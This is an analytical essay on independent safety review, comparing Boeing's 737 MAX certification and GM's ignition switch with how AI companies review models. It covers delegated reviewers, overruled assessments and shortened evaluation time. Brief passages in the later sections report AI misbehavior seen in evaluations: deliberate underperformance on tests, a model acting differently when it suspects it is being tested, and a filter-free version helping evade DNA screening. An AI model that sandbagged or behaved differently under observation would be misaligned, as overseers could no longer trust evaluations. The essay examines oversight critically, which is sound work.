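Boeing's lawyers told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020 that the company had not hidden MCAS. They wrote that Boeing employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to regulators and customers by name and had called it "new". Boeing also said it had told the FAA about the system's wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during certification flights.

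The committee accepted some of this. Boeing had sometimes described MCAS to the FAA as new, and in 2014 it gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides on the system. But to classify MCAS, an engineer also needs to know how many sensors can trigger it, how far it can move the stabilizer and whether it can repeat. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the system's architecture, its inputs or the limits of its authority. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know that Boeing had just increased the system's range. Boeing's reply fairly answers a charge of total concealment, but it does not explain why the classification stayed the same.

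Another defense is that a new type certificate would not have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. After the crashes, the Secretary of Transportation set up the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the committee said it had asked a wide range of people in aviation about this, and each expert agreed. The committee also found that the FAA had followed its rules in treating the MAX as an amended design.

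This defense is persuasive for MCAS itself. MCAS was a changed part, so it had to meet current standards under either kind of certificate, and a new certificate would not have corrected the four-second assumption. The defense is weaker for the parts Boeing carried over. A new certificate would have required another look at the sensors and made it harder to keep the old alerting system. The Special Committee itself wanted more attention to how changed parts interact with the rest of an aircraft.

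Its method also limits how far readers can rely on the answer. It described its work as "collaborative, not investigatory", and many of the people it consulted worked for the FAA or the industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Both views can be right, because the FAA could have examined MCAS more closely without requiring a new certificate. The choice of certificate probably mattered less than the decisions to treat MCAS as familiar and its failure as less than catastrophic.

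People sometimes take Forkner's acquittal as a further defense of Boeing. Federal prosecutors charged the Boeing pilot with fraud in 2021, alleging that Forkner had learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speed and had kept this from the FAA officials responsible for training. In a message to a colleague that month, Forkner wrote of having unknowingly lied to regulators. The defense argued that Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the redesign and that the company had made Forkner a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022.

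The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved that one person committed fraud, not whether MCAS was classified correctly. If the defense was correct, Boeing's process was even worse, because the person asking to remove MCAS from the manual did not know how it had been redesigned. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, told the House committee that Forkner's team should have heard about the redesign, but neither was certain that it had. In January 2021, under an agreement that let it avoid trial, Boeing had already admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company has its own reasons for signing such an agreement, so the admission is weak evidence against either pilot. But it is hard to reconcile with Boeing's claim four months earlier that it had made MCAS clear to the FAA.

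### General Motors' ignition switch

A classification can also be wrong from the start because nobody has checked what else depends on a part. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars, the ignition key turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes.

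GM engineers knew about this by the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. They classed it as a customer convenience problem because they thought a driver could still control a stalled car. In 2005, the company rejected several fixes, partly because of cost. It advised dealers to tell customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

Turning the key out of "run" also disabled the airbags. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who investigated for GM's board in 2014, found that the engineers who classified the problem had not made that connection. A Wisconsin state trooper made it in a 2007 report on a fatal Cobalt crash, and a copy reached GM's files. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

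Classifying the switch problem as a safety issue would have changed how GM weighed the cost of a fix, since a company can reasonably decline to spend much on an inconvenience. GM should have reconsidered the classification after the trooper's report, even though the switch had not changed.

### When to reclassify

A reviewer should expect a new classification whenever there is a change in a product's function, its authority, or the assumptions behind its classification. Function means what the product does and in what conditions. Authority means how much it can do without a person's approval, including how fast and how often. The March 2016 redesign changed both the function and the authority of MCAS, and the 2012 simulator result had already cast doubt on an important assumption.

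Boeing made hundreds of changes to the 737, too many to review each one in full. Rechecking how a change was classified takes much less work. Someone compares the current product with the facts that justified the original class, and orders more tests only if those facts no longer hold. For MCAS, the comparison would have fit on one page: the 0.6-degree limit, the g-force condition, the four-second response and the pilots' knowledge of the system. By the evening of March 30, 2016, the 0.6-degree limit and the g-force condition no longer held at low speed, and the FAA had agreed to remove the description of MCAS from the manual.

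The same comparison works for an AI model that a company has classed as an incremental update. If the company gives the model new tools, access to more systems or permission to act without approval, its authority has grown even if its weights are unchanged. A reviewer should find the first document that assigned the class, list the facts it relied on, and check each against the product now in use.

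## Who decided, and on whose behalf

A review can have every required signature and still not be independent, because the person who signs may depend on the people who want the launch for pay and promotion. The same problem arises when such a person decides that no signature is needed. In 2013, a Boeing employee acting as the FAA's authorized representative agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. US law allowed this, and Boeing employees did most of the MAX's certification work on the FAA's behalf.

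### Why regulators let companies check themselves

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees decide, on the regulator's behalf, whether the company's products comply with regulations. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals and organizations, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The engineers who best understand a new system usually work for its manufacturer, and certification would take far longer if government staff had to approve every routine item.

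The FAA also had few people overseeing Boeing. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the office responsible had about 45 employees. Its 24 engineers, only six of them senior, oversaw about 1,500 authorized representatives, or roughly 60 per engineer, and also had certification work of their own.

Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. The FAA used to appoint representatives individually and give each a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which let experienced manufacturers appoint and manage their own representatives, and Boeing received its ODA in 2009. Boeing managers and advisers then passed questions between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, which saved the agency time but left it with less direct contact. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that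 representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but the engineer thought this check had gone.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep new or critical designs for itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated those too.

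A large share of delegated work is not alarming in itself. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of their own certification work in 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But most of the aircraft flying then predated the ODA system, which lets a company choose the delegates, so this record is better evidence for delegation in general than for that system. Which tasks the regulator keeps matters more than the share it delegates, and on the MAX it delegated tasks it should have kept.

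### What the representatives did not pass on

After the June 2016 test flight on which MCAS kept activating, a representative questioned whether pilots could counteract it. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The representative did not tell the FAA. Several others knew about the 10-second simulator result and did not pass it on either.

The representatives had no duty to report such concerns, and they had seen colleagues examine the concerns and explain them away. An engineer in that position has little reason to go directly to the regulator. Boeing's procedures also made this harder, because representatives could contact the FAA office directly only with technical questions about how to show compliance. The regulator could therefore miss important information without anyone deciding to hide it.

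A third case is harder to excuse. In 2017, a representative knew that most MAX aircraft lacked a working alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, but it was part of the aircraft's approved design, so every delivered aircraft had to have a working one. The representative did not inform the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the agency or customers about the fault.

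At least one representative saw that the arrangement was failing and, in a February 2016 email, described a "crisis in confidence" because some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans while others gave it none. Representatives were agreeing to changes without knowing what the FAA believed it had accepted, though their approvals would have looked complete in the files.

### The surveys of Boeing's representatives

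In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted as the FAA's representatives. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% reported potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who perceived pressure had encountered it more than once. They cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about being both a company expert and an FAA representative.

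A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. He acknowledged that the company faced competitive pressure but said it never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, said the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it.

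Knowing how to report pressure does little for someone who is afraid to report it, so Muilenburg's figure does not rebut the 29% figure. But the survey is not direct evidence about MCAS. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* noted that it covered staff working on a range of airliners, and "potential" pressure could include anything from a threat to an impatient email.

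Later surveys show some improvement. The figures after 2016 come from Gates, in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*.

| Year | Who ran the survey | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared retaliation for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA, with a sample of representatives | 35% described an environment that did not support their independence | No figure |
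| 2022 | Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, for Boeing | 14% | 24% |

The fall from 44% to 14% may be partly due to wording, since one survey asked about undue pressure and the other about interference. Fear of retaliation fell much less. Boeing's 24% was not far above the rate at a typical large multinational, which Soltes put at about 20%. But these employees were acting for a government regulator, and Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the result terrible. When Soltes asked whether interference had eased, 49% of the representatives said yes and 45% saw no change.

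### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions address particular failures on the MAX. The FAA must now approve each new representative a company selects for design work, and a company may not stop representatives from talking to the agency. It is illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with a representative's work. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

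The law left the representatives on the company's payroll. It also required an expert panel to examine whether the reforms were working. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

Boeing had by then separated the management of its representatives from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to help the representatives with concerns. The panel found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But company managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some representatives described changes in their leaders' behavior, or new assignments they had not asked for, after someone raised a concern.

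Some representatives had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so their reporting line had changed only "on paper". This is the most useful finding for anyone judging a reorganization. The panel learned it by asking people whom they actually reported to, which an organization chart would not have shown. Boeing's written procedures also still described the former structure, and the company gave the panel no measurements showing that its reforms worked.

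The panel also heard that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the representatives and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. The House investigators had earlier found cases in which senior FAA officials sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including one over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey that ended in 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, so the true share could be quite different. Still, making company representatives more independent achieves little if the regulator's managers can overrule them in agreements with the company.

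### What the FAA took back and returned

The FAA took over the final checks on every 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and on every 787 in 2022, because of production problems. These checks lead to an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. They are separate from design approval, where the review of MCAS failed. Boeing kept its wider ODA throughout. The FAA renewed it in 2022 for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested, and in 2025 for three more.

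On September 29, 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternating weeks with government inspectors (FAA, 2025). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency returned full authority for both models in July 2026, after concluding that Boeing and the inspectors were reaching similar findings. The agency said its inspectors could then spend more time finding defects earlier in production.

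Having Boeing and the FAA check aircraft in alternating weeks is a clever way to test a delegated checker, because it lets the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own. But the test is limited, because Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching. Agreement about finished aircraft is also weak evidence that a representative would report doubts about a new design.

The FAA was more cautious about design. When it approved the MAX-7, the smallest version, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). Boeing had misjudged or played down most of these on the original MAX. The review took almost a decade, including time for Boeing to redesign parts of the aircraft. To do this much checking itself, a regulator needs many more engineers or has to accept long delays.

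### "Legal says it doesn't need review"

At most AI companies, the people who review a product, the people who want to launch it and the people who can exempt it from review all work for the same chief executive. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave an example of this in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

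Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Keach Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, Murati contacted Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

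This gate held because Murati asked the person who had supposedly made the ruling, and because she was senior enough to act on the answer. A product manager who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have gone ahead.

Murati spoke under oath, but she has reasons to be critical of Altman. She briefly replaced him as chief executive in 2023 and now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Her testimony is also better evidence that the statement was wrong than that Altman knew it was wrong. Futurism's *Under Oath* said Altman had "incorrectly" told her about the clearance, which could reflect a misunderstanding with a lawyer.

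Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility during cross-examination. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. That answer has no bearing on what the legal department had decided about the model, though it may describe Musk's motives fairly. A dated email from Kwon's department would be relevant evidence of what it had decided.

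Even a real legal opinion would have been weak grounds for skipping the review, because lawyers were not the right people to judge whether the model was dangerous enough to need one. They could say whether OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its partner on the board, required a review of this model. When a company says a department cleared a product, it is worth checking what question that department answered.

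### Who may change a reviewer's assessment

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of the chatbot Bard, The New York Times reported that April. They thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to people the newspaper interviewed, Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the risks.

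Gennai disputed this and told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to consider. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with added guardrails and disclaimers.

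In both accounts, Gennai changed the assessment before the senior leaders decided. A manager may properly correct a reviewer's errors, and Gennai's version may be entirely accurate. The document's edit history would show which risks she added and which she toned down. The missing recommendation is a bigger problem, because leaders who read only the final version might not have known that two reviewers opposed the launch. Gennai could have left their recommendation in and written her disagreement below it.

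Her explanation also shows that a label can affect reviewers' authority as well as the amount of testing. Calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' right to recommend against it. Google still released the chatbot to the public, and the group that approved it included leaders with a direct interest in the product.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has moved much of the decision from reviewers to software and product teams. In May 2025, NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new features and updates to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, risk specialists had to approve a change before its release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for launch. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. According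 to internal documents that NPR reviewed, human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

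Companies have good reason to automate some of this work. A company that makes thousands of small changes cannot give each one a careful human review, and specialists who review minor changes, such as new button colors, have less time for dangerous products. Software also applies the same rules to everyone, and managers cannot influence its decisions by threatening a reviewer's pay.

The software can miss risks because it depends on the team's answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. A team that overlooks a risk will leave it out of the questionnaire, and the approval will look the same as a sound one.

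Meta could test its system much as the FAA tested Boeing. Human reviewers would assess a random sample of the projects that the software had approved, without seeing its decision, and Meta would publish how often they disagreed with the software. The sample has to include projects that teams called routine, because nobody else will examine those.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun giving outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

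OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

| Who checks | Who employs them | Who makes the launch decision | Who can change, redact or delay their findings |
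|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing, with FAA approval of new ones | The FAA approves the design | Boeing may not stop them from talking to the FAA |
| Google's Bard reviewers, 2023 | Google | Senior Google leaders | The head of their group edited the assessment |
| Meta's automated system | Meta owns the software | The product team, once it confirms that it has met the requirements | The team shapes the result through its answers |
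| METR staff at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organizations | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are somewhat stronger on publication, since they rule out a veto and describe the permitted redactions as narrow. Much depends on who decides whether a redaction is narrow enough. As a simple safeguard, the evaluators could mark each redaction and state publicly if one changed their conclusion. OpenAI's right to request a delay could be harmless if assessors are free to refuse, but a report published after a launch cannot affect the decision to go ahead. An agreed scope carries a similar risk, because an assessor may report honestly on everything they were allowed to examine and still omit the main danger.

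Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

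Even examiners with public authority can come under pressure. In 2013, Carmen Segarra sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, alleging that it had fired her as an examiner of Goldman Sachs because she refused to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds without deciding whether her allegation was true. Evaluators who work inside a company for years also come to know and like its staff, so it would be sensible to rotate them.

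### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees who are willing to talk, however much access the evaluators have. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details.

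The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

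The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI has to protect secrets that could help criminals or competitors. It would also struggle to keep outside assessors on site without enforcing rules on sensitive information. But a company that decides what its staff may tell an investigator has some control over what the investigation finds.

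Chan's reporting includes no description from OpenAI of the information involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether dismissal was proportionate. An independent investigator would need the messages themselves and the policy that applied when the researchers shared the material. METR could say whether it had asked for what it received. The investigator would also need to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches unrelated to safety, and whether anyone involved in the decision was responsible for the work METR was investigating.

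The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because other employees may not know exactly what is allowed and may say less. Boeing learned how many of its representatives feared retaliation only by asking them. OpenAI's outside assessors could run a similar anonymous survey each year of the staff they work with and publish the results without the company's edits.

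## Whether the reviewers had enough time

Reviewers will learn little if they first see a model three days before its release, even if nobody can overrule them. This is most likely to happen when a company fixes the launch date before the model is ready. Testing comes last, so if training overruns by two weeks, the testers usually lose that much time.

Reviewers who are short of time can drop some tests, run them on an earlier version of the model, or finish them after the company has decided to launch. The files will still contain a safety report with a plausible date. A bad result also becomes harder to act on as the launch date approaches. Months ahead, it might cause a delay that no customer notices, but in launch week the company would have to cancel an announcement and explain why. Managers then tend to want proof that the model is dangerous before they will stop the launch, although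 the review was supposed to require evidence that the model was safe enough to release.

### What an evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. The work usually goes through these steps:

1. Testers decide which harms to test for and write tasks that stand in for them.
2. They connect the model to its tools and check that everything works.
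3. They run the automated tasks, then read the records to learn why the model failed where it did.
4. They improve the instructions and tools, and run the tasks again.
5. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or volunteers attempt a hard task with it and graders score their work.
6. The company repairs what the testers found, and the testers check the version it will release.
7. The testers write a report, and the people who decide on the launch read it.

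Testers can write tasks and recruit experts before the model exists, and separate teams can test biology and cybersecurity at the same time. But testers can't improve the instructions until they know why the model failed, grade volunteers' work until it is finished, or retest a fix until the company has made it. Extra computers speed up the automated runs but do little for the other steps.

Anthropic's biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrate how much human work an evaluation can involve. Participants had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help, and graders scored the results. Most participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model, according to passages from the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days,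 up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Checking that estimate with a comparison group working unaided would take three weeks before grading began.

### The GPT-4o week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, when its Preparedness Framework was five months old. In July, The Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the catastrophic-risk evaluations into one week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said.

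OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of its Preparedness team said that a week had been enough for the tests but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". The representative had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the evaluations for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

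The fallback plan is the best part of this account. If the tests went badly, OpenAI could reject the new version and still have a product to announce. The plan also makes the party less damning, since there would have been a launch to celebrate either way. But it could only help with dangers that a week of testing would reveal. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results, and rehearsal by the testers could not fix that.

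OpenAI's testing extended beyond that week. Outside experts attacked versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that OpenAI held back the voice features for more safety testing, so some of the later work may have concerned those features.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the short schedule probably did not cause reviewers to miss a catastrophic danger, but it did show how the new process worked under pressure. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The Preparedness representative concluded, "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

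### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted the new schedule with the six months OpenAI had allowed for GPT-4, and quoted a current tester who thought the company should become more cautious as its models improved.

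The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the cut in testing time. In 2022, testers had to invent many of their methods, which later teams could reuse. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. But a person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI would need to show that its newer methods could find such abilities in days.

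### How much time outside testers get

Few companies publish how long their own staff spend on safety tests, but system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give the time that outside evaluators had. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects these figures. Chen did the research with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advises readers to verify the figures, which means looking them up in the original documents. The list leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

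METR had 10 business days with each of two Claude models, according to its summaries on Mythos 5.1 (2026) and Opus 5.5 (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, gave its testing dates for OpenAI's newest flagship in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

The EU's Code of Practice provides a useful yardstick. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. The table converts calendar time into weekdays for comparison.

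| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported time | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 25% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | about 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | about 30% |
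| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 3 weeks, to the final report | about 75% |

All of these evaluations took less than 20 business days, though the times did not steadily decrease. The times also depend on which start and end dates are used. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, or about 20 business days. It spent three of those weeks on the evaluation, and OpenAI had METR's preliminary results for only the last six days.

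The Code appeared in July 2025, so it did not apply to GPT-4.5. It describes 20 days only as appropriate, which allows for justified exceptions. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and signatories can expect a "reduced administrative burden", according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It is fair to ask them to justify any exception. Giving one institute three days would not prove a breach, because Anthropic's own staff may have tested Opus 4.6 for much longer.

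Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, also received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. Apollo found that the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. New experiments to address this would have taken a long time, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful than issuing a reassuring report based on tests Apollo did not trust. Someone who read only that Apollo had access might wrongly count it as an outside check.

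Some evaluators get no time at all. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to the model before its launch on September 1, 2026, although similar US organizations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The system card for Mythos 5.2, two months later, again included a section on the institute's tests.

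Mythos 5.2 raises a different concern, that the model may have changed between testing and release. METR (2026) dated its observations September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had almost seven weeks to act on the findings, far longer than companies have after most evaluators' reports. But METR had tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic could have changed the model a good deal in that time. Readers can rely on METR's findings for the released version only if Anthropic can show what it changed after September 23.

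The GPT-6.2 evaluation handled the limited review time well. SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. One of the versions it tested had OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, to show how the model itself would respond. That version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same kind of test.

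On November 6, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so most users could not have exploited the problem. It still mattered, because someone might get past the filters, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer. If SecureBio had received the model only in the last week before the release, it could have reported the problem but would have had little chance to check the fix.

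### Twenty days cut to five

The following schedule is invented but includes the usual steps. In the 20-day plan, the testers have written the tasks and recruited the experts in advance, and the expert trial runs alongside the automated tests.

| Step | What it has to wait for | 20-day plan | 5-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the tools and check them | Access to the model | Days 1–2 | Day 1 |
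| First automated run | Working tools | Days 3–5 | Day 2 |
| Read the records and repair faulty tasks | The first run | Days 6–8 | Day 3, a small sample |
| Improve the instructions and run again | An explanation of the failures | Days 9–12 | Dropped |
| Expert trial and grading | Working tools | Days 3–12 | Dropped |
| Repair the safeguards | The findings | Days 13–15 | After launch |
| Test the release version | The repairs | Days 16–17 | Dropped |
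| Write the report | All results | Days 18–19 | Day 4 |
| Read the report and decide | The report | Day 20 | Day 5 |

Even with four times as many testers, the company could not fit the 20-day plan into five days, because the expert trial alone takes 10 days. The short plan omits the steps that check whether a low score is meaningful, but keeps those that produce a score and a report, so its paperwork would look much like that of the full evaluation.

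A short test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if the model builds a working attack on the second day. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, used a broken tool, misunderstood the instructions or deliberately underperformed.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If the model has it, the full evaluation would find it 90% of the time and the short one 40% of the time. Neither raises false alarms. If the full evaluation finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. If the short one finds nothing, the chance is still (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or about 13%. A company might accept a 2% chance but not a 13% chance, yet in both cases the testers would report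 that they found no evidence of the ability.

More days do not always solve the problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not establish the bound. It concluded that the model probably still could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks, written before the evaluation began.

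### Deadlines at Boeing and Twitter

The Boeing 737 MAX took more than five years to develop, so its reviewers had far more time than anyone testing an AI model, but schedule pressure still affected them. Managers kept clocks in a conference room counting down to program milestones. The House committee that investigated the crashes also found that Boeing had cut 2,000 planned hours for retesting the aircraft's electronics, 3,000 for flight test support and 8,000 for an engineering simulator.

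Countdown clocks are common in large projects, so they are weak evidence that reviewers were rushed. The lost simulator hours are more troubling, because the 10-second reaction that should have changed how Boeing classified an MCAS failure came from a simulator test. More sessions might have shown whether ordinary crews would react just as slowly.

After redesigning MCAS in March 2016, Boeing also had almost a year to reassess the system before the aircraft was approved, which was plenty of time. The deadline probably did its harm by making people reluctant to reopen finished work, which a reviewer couldn't see by only counting the days.

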